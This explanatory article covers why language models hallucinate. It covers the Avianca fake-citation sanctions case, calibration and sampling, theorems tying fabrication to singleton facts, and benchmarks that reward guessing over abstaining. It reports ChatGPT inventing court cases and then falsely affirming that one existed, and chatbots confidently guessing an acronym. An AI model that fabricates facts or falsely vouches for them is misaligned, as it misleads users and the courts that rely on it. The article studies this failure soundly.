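# Why language models make things up, and how conflicting instructions add to it

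## What hallucination means and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents and draft anything from letters to legal briefs. Some of the output is false but reads exactly like the true output. This is usually called hallucination, which means a plausible false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A hallucination that invents a specific detail, such as a name, date, quotation or source, is a fabrication.

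### A case from the courts

The best-documented examples of hallucination are in court filings. In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a metal serving cart that had struck his knee during a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents to show that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT. The resulting brief, filed in March 2023, cited decisions that neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court could find.

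The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) goes through Schwartz's requests one by one. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue his side of the point, and it did so without citing a case. He then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT supplied them. Six of the cases in the brief did not exist. One, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, came with a panel of three judges, a docket number and a page reference in the Federal Reporter, the standard series of US appeals decisions. The docket number and page reference belonged to other cases, one of the judges sat on a different court, and the text of the decision quoted further decisions that did not exist either. When Schwartz eventually asked whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and that he could find it in the main legal databases.

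Castel writes that when lawyers cite fake cases, the other side spends money exposing them, the court loses time, and the client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which listed 1,455 by May 2026. In November, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) put the total at more than 2,000 worldwide, over 800 of them involving licensed lawyers. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. The figure therefore counts what courts caught and wrote about. It can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how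 many filings used AI without trouble. Judges have made this mistake too. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal judge's order that cited a non-existent appeals decision and quoted invented passages of legislation. A law clerk had prepared the order with an AI tool. In October 2026, the appeals court took the case away from the judge.

### What the word covers

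The invented case *Varghese* would have been harmless in a courtroom novel. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguish creativity from hallucination by purpose. Creative output is deliberate and serves a goal, while a hallucination is something neither the designer nor the user wanted. They acknowledge that the line is unclear, since people looking for ideas sometimes value invented material. A simpler test may be whether the text presents the statement as fact. Someone who asks for a short story expects an invented judge, but someone who asks for a vivid biography of a real judge has not obviously agreed to an invented childhood. Much of the harm from hallucination comes from requests of this second kind.

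Hallucinating also differs from lying. A liar believes that a statement is false and wants someone else to believe it, and a hallucination requires neither. In his declaration to the court, Schwartz fairly described ChatGPT as responding "without regard for the truth of the answers it was providing". Some philosophers call such output bullshit, in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. Researchers dispute whether a model sometimes holds the right answer internally while it produces a wrong one. It would have to do at least that for its output to count as a lie.

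The boundary between hallucination and ordinary error is unclear. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) counts as hallucination a model's reply that the capital of France is Paris when it was told to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish. The definition given above excludes this case, because the reply is true and the model only failed to follow an instruction. The survey also includes a model that correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. This case fits the definition because the model presents a false statement as fact, even though the mistake came from its working and not from a missing fact. A hedged guess that turns out wrong is an ordinary error, as is a sentence too garbled to mislead anyone.

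The broadest definition counts every wrong output as a hallucination. Cossio (2025) sets it out in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, following an earlier theoretical paper. The function f gives the one correct output for each input s, and h[i] is the model after stage i of its training. The model hallucinates if at every stage i there is some input s for which h[i](s) ≠ f(s). Under this definition, every computable model can be proved to hallucinate. The proof puts all the models, at all their stages of training, in a numbered list, and numbers the possible inputs as well. It then defines f so that its value on the first input differs from the first model's output, its value on the second input differs from the second model's output, and so on, which makes every model on the list wrong on at least one input.

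The proof is sound, but people tend to read too much into it. It shows that for any model there is some function the model gets wrong, not how often models go wrong on questions that people ask. In the proof, each input has exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the question has an answer. The theorem therefore cannot settle whether a model could avoid false statements by declining to answer. Cossio concludes that nobody can eliminate hallucination entirely and that outside safeguards are essential. Both conclusions may well be right, but they need evidence beyond this proof.

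### Contradicting the world and contradicting a text

Huang and colleagues divide hallucinations into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with facts about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the material given to the model. The claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone contradicts a known fact, and the claim that building the Eiffel Tower led to the extinction of the "Parisian tiger" involves a made-up animal. In one of their faithfulness examples, the supplied passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary places it in the region's mountain ranges. The faithfulness category also includes answers that ignore the instruction or contradict themselves, like the translation and the equation above.

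The two standards can conflict. If the minutes of a meeting give the wrong date, a faithful summary repeats the error. Silently correcting the date would make the summary true but unfaithful to the minutes, and whether that is better depends on what the reader wanted.

Legal errors show why the distinction matters. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 documented errors. Of these, 53% were citations to cases that do not exist, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. An invented case is a factuality failure. A misdescribed case is a faithfulness failure if the lawyer had pasted the decision into the chat, and a factuality failure otherwise. The filing looks the same either way, but supplying the decision can help only if the model didn't already have it.

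Older work on machine-written summaries distinguishes, loosely, between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text. An extrinsic one adds something that the source does not support but that may be true. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a correct answer about the author of *Pride and Prejudice* with an added remark about when she finished the manuscript. Cossio, however, describes extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with the training data or with reality, and by that definition a true addition would not count. Anyone comparing two studies therefore has to check whether each judged the output against the source text, the training data or reality.

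Some people object to the word "hallucination" because in psychology it means a false perception, and a language model has no senses. Some authors prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for filling a gap in memory with invented detail and no intent to deceive. This is closer, since the failure is more like one of recall than of sight, but it still describes the model in terms of the human mind. The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that "hallucination" makes plain errors sound like charming quirks of the system. The word is still widely used, and the Cambridge Dictionary added the new sense in 2023.

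### How the text comes out

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens of thousands or more. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and any accompanying documents.

Generation is a loop. The model takes the whole sequence of tokens so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, a step known as sampling, and adds it to the end of the sequence. The model computes a fresh set of scores for the longer sequence, and so on until the draw produces a token that marks the end of the reply. For a prompt x and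 a reply made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on all the text before it, including the tokens the model has already chosen, and the generation loop has no step for deleting earlier tokens. Once the model has written *Varghese* as the name of an airline case, it is likely to continue with a court, a year and a set of facts, and unlikely to say that the case is made up. Newer models often write out pages of working before they answer, using the same token-by-token process, and many can search the web along the way. This gives them a chance to catch a mistake.

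Temperature is a setting that spreads or concentrates the probabilities before the software draws the next token. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to one. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 91%, 7% and 2%, and at 2 about 52%, 28% and 20%. The candidates keep the same ranking at every temperature. Near zero, the software picks the most likely token almost every time, even when that token is wrong, which makes the output repeatable, including its mistakes.

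### What a model stores

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through a very large collection of text. At each position it assigns a probability to the token that actually came next, and the training procedure nudges the weights so that this probability goes up. Huang and colleagues credit this stage with the model's grasp of syntax, its knowledge of the world and its ability to reason. No label tells the procedure which sentences are true, and a false sentence in the collection pulls on the weights just as a true one does. (Whether false output would follow even from a collection with no false sentences in it is a separate question, and the answer turns out to be yes for some kinds of fact.)

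A model fresh from pretraining mostly just continues text. Given a question, it may continue with another question, as in an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of instructions paired with good responses. In the classic method, people then rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers train the language model further to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Post-training changes which continuations are likely. Depending on the examples and scores, it can make a direct answer, a refusal or an admission of ignorance more probable.

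A model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its weights without looking anything up. Where a reference book has an entry for the capital of Australia, a model has a strong tendency to continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", a weaker tendency to continue it with "Sydney", and no separate record of which continuation is true. In that sense it has probabilistic knowledge of the world, but the probabilities attach to text, so they reflect both how things are and how people write about them. A model can therefore give a high probability to a false line from a well-known novel and a low probability to a true fact that few people ever wrote down. Models also learn the form of text much more easily than its content. Thousands of real citations share the pattern of volume, series, page, court and year, so a model can reproduce the pattern perfectly while the page number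 is little better than a random guess.

A prompt changes the probabilities but not the weights. When Schwartz asked for specific holdings, text in the form of a case citation became far more likely, but his request added no new case to the model. A specific prompt can bring out something stored in the weights that a vaguer one would miss. A prompt can also contain the needed facts itself, and fetching documents for that purpose is called retrieval. But a prompt cannot make the model recall something that training never stored, even if the user asks for it. For example, "Give me cases on this point" and "the cases must be real" are logically consistent, but a model with no such case in its weights and no way to look one up can satisfy only one of them. Demands in one prompt are conflicting instructions if the model cannot meet them all with the information available to it, whether or not they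 logically contradict each other.

### Confidence, declining and the arithmetic of error rates

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often those answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are correct. Calibration is different from accuracy. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but can't predict how the next toss will land.

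Calibration doesn't show in the prose either. "Does indeed exist" is a likely way to continue a conversation about a case, and a reader cannot tell from it what probability the model gave to *Varghese*. Software that can read the probabilities does better than a reader, but Alansari and Luqman note that detection methods based on a model's confidence often miss a hallucination when the model is highly confident in the wrong answer.

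Good calibration is useful mainly because it lets a system abstain, which means declining to answer by saying "I don't know" or asking for more information. A system could abstain whenever the probability it assigns to its answer falls below some threshold. With decent calibration, this would remove more wrong answers than right ones, but some right ones would be lost too.

Declining to answer also complicates the scoring. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, Model A answers 500 correctly and 300 wrongly, and declines 200. Model B performs the same on the first 800 but also answers the remaining 200 correctly.

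| Measure | How to work it out | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct answers ÷ all questions | 50% | 70% |
| Error rate | wrong answers ÷ all questions | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong share of non-correct responses | wrong answers ÷ (wrong + declined) | 60% | 100% |

Published results often use the name "hallucination rate" for either of the last two measures, so the same model on the same test can be reported at 30% or 60%. The error rate is how often a user can expect a false answer. The last measure is how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to give the right one. Model B answers more questions correctly than model A and makes exactly as many false statements, but it looks far worse on the last measure.

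## The view that fabrication follows from learning facts from limited text

Training text contains many false statements, and models repeat some of them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model would make false statements after pretraining even if every statement in its training text were true. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. A preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), had set out most of the argument in September 2025.

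The argument starts from the difference between facts that follow rules and facts that don't. Spelling and grammar follow rules, so a model trained on enough examples can handle new sentences. But nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model can learn it only if it appears in the training text, and no collection of text contains everyone's birthday.

A model that lacks a fact could say "I don't know", so missing facts alone don't explain false statements. A model that always said this would make no errors, and neither would one that only recited documents from an error-free training set. But both would predict text poorly, and pretraining rewards prediction. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate the conflict with a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday.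 A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write that. But a model that writes whole sentences of this kind from scratch, filling in the names and places, will nearly always produce a falsehood.

### Turning a generator into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues make this precise with a task they call Is-It-Valid, which consists of deciding whether a given piece of text is valid or an error. Any language model can be used to do this task, though not necessarily well, by answering "valid" when the probability the model gives to the text is above a threshold. Their main theorem is that a model that does badly at this task must also generate errors, at a rate at least roughly twice its misclassification rate.

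The theorem uses these quantities:

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the number of texts in each. "I don't know" counts as valid.
- p is the probability distribution of the training text, which gives no probability to errors.
- q is the model's own distribution after pretraining, and err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
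- errᵢᵢᵥ is the misclassification rate on a test in which half the items come from p and the other half are errors picked evenly from E. The classifier answers "valid" when q(x) > 1/|E|.
- δ is the gap between how often the model generates texts above that threshold and how often the same texts occur under p.

Theorem 1 holds for any model:

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. The first is to accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so accepting one adds that much to errᵢᵢᵥ. But the classifier accepts only texts that the model generates with probability above 1/|E|, so the same error adds more than twice as much to err.

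Now suppose the classifier rejects valid texts that make up a share r of the training distribution. They are r/2 of the test, so they add r/2 to errᵢᵢᵥ. By the definition of δ, the model must generate texts below the threshold with a total probability of at least r − δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this probability, because there are only |V| of them and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least r − δ − |V|/|E|, must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

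Suppose the training distribution always gives the right date for one person's birthday, but the sample that the model trained on never mentioned it. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"). A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates gives each one about 0.274%, just below the threshold of 1/364, or 0.275%. The classifier therefore rejects every response. It classifies every error correctly and every valid response incorrectly, so errᵢᵢᵥ is 50%. No response is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 99.45%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.73%.

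Theorem 2 extends the result to models that respond to prompts. It replaces |V| with the largest number of valid responses, and |E| with the smallest number of wrong responses, to any prompt. Theorem 1 is the special case in which the prompt is empty.

Both theorems matter only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. One can multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a common factor, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. The size of δ equals the slope of the training loss (the measure of bad prediction that pretraining minimises) as this factor moves away from 1. If δ is not zero, a slight adjustment to the factor would improve the model's predictions, so training has not finished. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make roughly such an adjustment, which seems safe for a large network. A small δ is also a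 much weaker condition than full calibration, because it compares the model with the text at only one threshold. A model that gave every plausible text the same probability would meet this condition without having learned anything.

### Facts that appear only once

A simple method devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953 can estimate quantities such as how often a model will face a fact that its training text lacked. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 12 of them are of species that appear only once in the notebook, Turing's estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 12%. Statisticians call this quantity the missing mass. The estimate works because, if one sighting is crossed out at random, the chance that its species appears nowhere else in the notebook is 12 in 100, and the next sighting is in much the same position as the one crossed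 out.

The equivalent for facts is the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. A response of "I don't know" does not count as an answer.

Theorem 3 applies this to a simplified world of arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, chosen randomly and independently. The training text gives that answer a fixed fraction of the time and otherwise contains an abstention. Training cannot depend on the answers to questions left unanswered in the training text, so the proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats those answers as if they were chosen after training ends. The classifier's expected misclassification rate on these questions is therefore one half. Doubling it, as in Theorem 2, gives an error rate close to the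 missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources would concern people whose birthday is missing from the training text. A calibrated model gives a date about as often as those sources do, so it gives dates for these people too. Those dates are nearly always wrong, so the model errs on at least about 20% of birthdays.

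The theorem holds even if models remember every fact that appeared only once, though they may well forget some. The supplement describes an algorithm that remembers every answer in the training data. On the remaining questions, it abstains at the rate found in the text and otherwise picks an answer at random. This algorithm is calibrated, and its error rate is still close to the singleton rate. Its errors concern people who never appeared in the training data, and the number of people who appeared once only indicates how many of those there are. The algorithm also shows that nobody could prove a much higher minimum error rate for this simplified world.

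The full statement of Theorem 3 is that, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays m is 364, so 2/m takes off only about half a percentage point. The term in N is less innocent. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, it has these effects:

| Training examples (N) | Deduction for sample size | Minimum error rate |
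|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

The bound permits an error rate of zero when there are fewer than roughly 330,000 examples. The same is true for questions with few possible answers. A four-option question has three wrong answers, so the 2/m term alone lowers the bound by 67 percentage points. The bound also permits an error rate of zero when the singleton rate is zero, as it nearly is for capital cities. Models rarely get capitals wrong, but the theorem doesn't predict this, because a minimum of zero is compatible with any error rate. It does show that this particular pressure towards error is absent for capitals.

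Kalai and Vempala had earlier proved a similar bound, in which the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear once in the training text, minus miscalibration and minus corrections that are usually small. Their version had no prompts and no option to abstain. They also argue that many facts can appear only once even in a collection the size of the web. Developers try to remove duplicates from training text, and in many kinds of data the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. The facts that come to mind most easily are well known, but the web also contains many meeting minutes and obituaries that were never copied.

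The 20% figure depends on two simplifications. The first is that the questions come from the same distribution as the training text, which is unrealistic. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher for that reason, but users who ask mainly about celebrities would presumably see fewer errors. The second is that facts are wholly arbitrary, which they seldom are. For example, a model can use a person's name to guess their birthplace better than chance, even if the birthplace wasn't in its training text. Birthdays fit the theory well because they are close to arbitrary.

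### Errors from a poor model

Some errors have nothing to do with missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials that the preprint reports, and other models gave answers as high as 7. The right answer is 1, and the question contains all the information needed to find it. The likely cause is that models process tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its working, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign that V3 is a poor model for the task, assuming that the two had similar training data.

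Theorem 4 covers the simplest case of a poor model, in which every prompt has exactly one valid response and at least C possible ones. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type could achieve in the Is-It-Valid task, with the best choice of threshold. Then

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

This bound has no δ term, so it applies whether or not the model is calibrated. The paper's example is the trigram model, which was common in the 1980s and 1990s and predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same prompt with "He", the model has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so any trigram model makes the same prediction for both. With C = 2 and opt = 1/2, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

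Kalai and colleagues need this category to explain invented references, because the singleton rate explains them poorly. Authors want people to find their work, so the title of a real article turns up on home pages, CVs, indexes and the reference lists of other articles. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that a high error rate does not contradict a low minimum. They suggest that a neural network may simply be a less reliable store of titles than a database. Kalai and Vempala had similarly suggested that a model may have far more parameters than there are articles, but has to use them to store everything else as well.

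This may be right, but neither paper tests it. Theorem 1 still applies to references. It implies that a calibrated model which cannot tell real references from invented ones will invent some, but it doesn't explain why the model cannot tell them apart. A model may also invent references because the request has no true answer to recall, which may have been the case when Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases on a narrow point of law. Kalai and Vempala mention an extreme example, a prompt that begins to list the names of "The 15 Elves of San Salami".

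The preprint lists other causes that the singleton rate leaves out. Models copy errors from their training text. They also make mistakes on unfamiliar variants of familiar questions, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead. Some questions are too hard for any computer to answer in a reasonable time, such as what an encrypted message says. The theory is best read as describing one cause that would remain if developers removed the others.

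### Testing the relationship

It is hard to count how often each fact appears in a commercial model's training data, so the main test uses small models and controlled data. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often each record was repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

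For a perfectly calibrated model, the theory would require a rise to nearly 100%, but the bigram models became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose, which lowers the minimum the theory requires. Miao and Kearns found that the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model and data, so they tested only the direction of the relationship. A bigram model is also a poor model in the sense above, since it can combine two true records into a false one.

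They then fine-tuned four language models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on made-up biographies with seven details each, such as a birth date, a college and an employer. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. At lower rates, the models again produced fewer false details and learned faster.

In the more surprising experiment, Miao and Kearns made calibration worse on purpose. With the singleton rate fixed at 27.65%, they trained the smaller T5 model normally for two thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. The theory would predict this, since the bound weakens as miscalibration grows. The model's accuracy when asked for a specific detail stayed roughly the same, whereas it would have kept improving slowly under ordinary training.

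But the result depended on the type of model. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition made hallucination worse. Repeating examples at the start of training reduced it, but only by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in free generation, where the model can produce any biographies. Repetition made the model produce more biographies of people whose details it had learned well, so the lower hallucination rate doesn't help a user who asks about someone whose details it learned poorly.

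Kalai and colleagues cite this work as largely corroborating their theory, and it does support the direction of the effect. But it is not a fully independent check. Kalai and Vempala are thanked for discussions in the published version, which lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, and those initials and employers match the same two people. The models were also small and several years old, and the facts were tidy records. A test on a large model, using counts from its actual pretraining data, would be more convincing.

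### From pretrained models to assistants

Theorems 1 to 3 all subtract δ, so a model that is badly enough calibrated escapes them. Post-training tends to produce such models. The preprint reproduces OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely, and afterwards they matched much less well. (Kalai and Vempala caution that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from the kind in their theorem.)

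The theorems therefore cannot predict how often ChatGPT or Claude will invent a birthday. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues write that "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models fresh from pretraining. Their counterexample is a system that never hallucinates because it uses a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would have little practical use, but it shows that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, and that a developer who wants a truthful assistant has to sacrifice some of its accuracy at predicting text.

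Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that not every loss of calibration prevents hallucination. They work in Kalai and Vempala's framework and define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. If all the training data is true, a model that hallucinates must be innovating, since every false statement is new. They prove that the converse also holds with high probability, so a model that innovates will hallucinate whether or not it is calibrated. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps innovating. Poor calibration therefore helps only if it keeps the model to statements in its training data.

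The proof assumes that true statements are rare among plausible ones, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data. The second assumption rules out reasoning. Someone who knows that Ann was born in 1950 and Bob in 1960 can infer that Ann is older, and even if nobody has written that down, it is more likely to be true than its opposite. The result is persuasive for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, but it gives no reason to think that a model must hallucinate whenever it draws a conclusion. It also doesn't rule out abstention, because "I don't know" is a sentence the model will almost certainly have seen in training.

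### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

A separate argument does not depend on training data. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give the proof described earlier, which constructs a correct-answer function that disagrees with every model on a list. They strengthen it by making the correct answer to the i-th question differ from the outputs of all of the first i models, so that every model on the list is wrong on infinitely many questions. They also show that any computable model, whatever its design or training, gets some computable function wrong infinitely often. It follows that no model can remove all its own errors by checking its work.

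This argument does not depend on calibration, so unlike Kalai's theorems it covers deployed assistants. But it covers every other computer program too. Spreadsheets and autopilots also fail to compute every computable function, which is not a problem because no one needs them to.

Xu and colleagues give some concrete problems on which failure is certain. One is to list every string of a given length made from two characters. The list doubles with each extra character and passes a million entries at length 20, so a model whose running time grows more slowly than the list must eventually fail. These limits are real, but they have little to do with invented court cases. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not account for errors on problems within a model's computational reach, which is where most of the errors people complain about seem to lie.

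Xu and colleagues also concede two limits on their claim. Their theorem about single models does not apply when the system receives information about the right answers from outside its training examples, such as from a search engine or a database. And despite their strict definition, they accept in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates. However often a model says "I don't know", the proof applies to it only if it answers some question outside its training data. Even then, the proof shows only that the model errs under some possible set of correct answers, which need not be the real one.

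Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply on different grounds in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the theorem and prove a stronger version, in which there is a single set of correct answers that every model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. But those inputs can have a tiny total probability, because very long inputs are rare and there are only finitely many short ones. They prove that enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes. If a model often hallucinates in practice, they argue, the cause is its data or its algorithm, not the limits of computation.

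The weak point of this reply is that it requires enough data. Its theorem assumes nothing about how correct answers relate to one another, so in the worst case a model has to learn them one by one, and the text needed may not exist. Most people's birthdays, for example, are not on the web at all. Kalai's theorems describe this situation. The results are compatible because errors become negligible with unlimited data, even though a calibrated model makes them at a predictable minimum rate with the data available.

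Abstaining is then the remaining option for a model short of data. The preprint cites other theoretical work in which models that go beyond their training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model that abstains to avoid errors will therefore also withhold some answers that would have been right. How many it withholds depends on how well it can identify the questions it is likely to get wrong, which none of these proofs addresses. Developers must also be willing to lose those answers, and Kalai and colleagues think that the usual ways of scoring models give them good reason not to be.

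## The view that scoring rewards guessing

Developers usually compare models by accuracy, the share of questions they get right. Under this scoring, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses tends to outscore an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes abstains. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models still hallucinate after post-training. Developers know many ways to reduce hallucination, but methods that make a model express uncertainty also tend to lower its accuracy score.

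In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it didn't know or asked for more context. Students also guess in exams that have no penalty for wrong answers. People guess less in everyday life, but the researchers describe language models as always in exam mode.

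### Why guessing wins under plain accuracy

A binary grader gives 1 for a right response and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. Observation 1 in the *Nature* paper is that abstaining is never the best response under such a grader, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

The proof starts from the fact that a response's expected score is the probability that it is right. Some response must be right, so these probabilities add up to at least 1 across all possible responses. There are finitely many responses, so at least one of them has a probability above zero. Giving that response therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores zero.

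If wrong answers lose no points, guessing raises a model's expected score however small the chance of being right. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being a stranger's birthday, so a model that guesses on 10,000 such questions would, on average, score about 27 points and make about 9,973 false statements. A model that abstains on all of them would score zero and rank lower, even though it makes no false statements.

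### The threshold for answering

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is p − L(1 − p). This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so a model should answer only if

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Plain accuracy has no penalty, so its threshold is zero. The expected scores from answering are:

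| Chance of being right | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Here p is the real chance of being right, so a poorly calibrated model will lose points even if it applies the rule correctly. For example, a model that assigns 80% confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time will answer when L is 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

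Some school exams have long used negative marking, and Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the same trade-off in recognition systems. They propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. With a closed rubric, the prompt leaves out how the grader treats errors. An open rubric for plain accuracy states that only fully correct answers earn credit, "so make your best guess if unsure". An open rubric with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer instructs the model to abstain if its answer is less than 50% likely to be right.

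Rewarding abstention gives the same incentive as penalizing errors. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L, where L = t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues mostly use the abstention reward because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

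### What popular benchmarks reward

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests used in four influential leaderboards. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combined existing tests. The other two each ranked models on a single test: SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions.

Nine of the ten benchmarks gave essentially no credit for abstaining. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA had no "I don't know" option. SWE-bench gave a model zero whether it submitted a faulty fix or admitted that it had not found a working one.

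The partial exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with issues such as factual errors or hallucinations. A reply that says "I don't know" could therefore score lower than one that contains a hallucination.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error.

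The review's conclusion depends on which tests count as influential. HELM as a whole has hundreds of tests, and some reward "I don't know", such as a test of social bias in which it is often the right answer. Kalai and colleagues chose the tests on the main leaderboards because those get the attention. Their review is also somewhat out of date. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a well-known composite ranking, the Intelligence Index, and its *AA-Omniscience* page shows that by April 2026 one of the ten tests in the index penalized errors.

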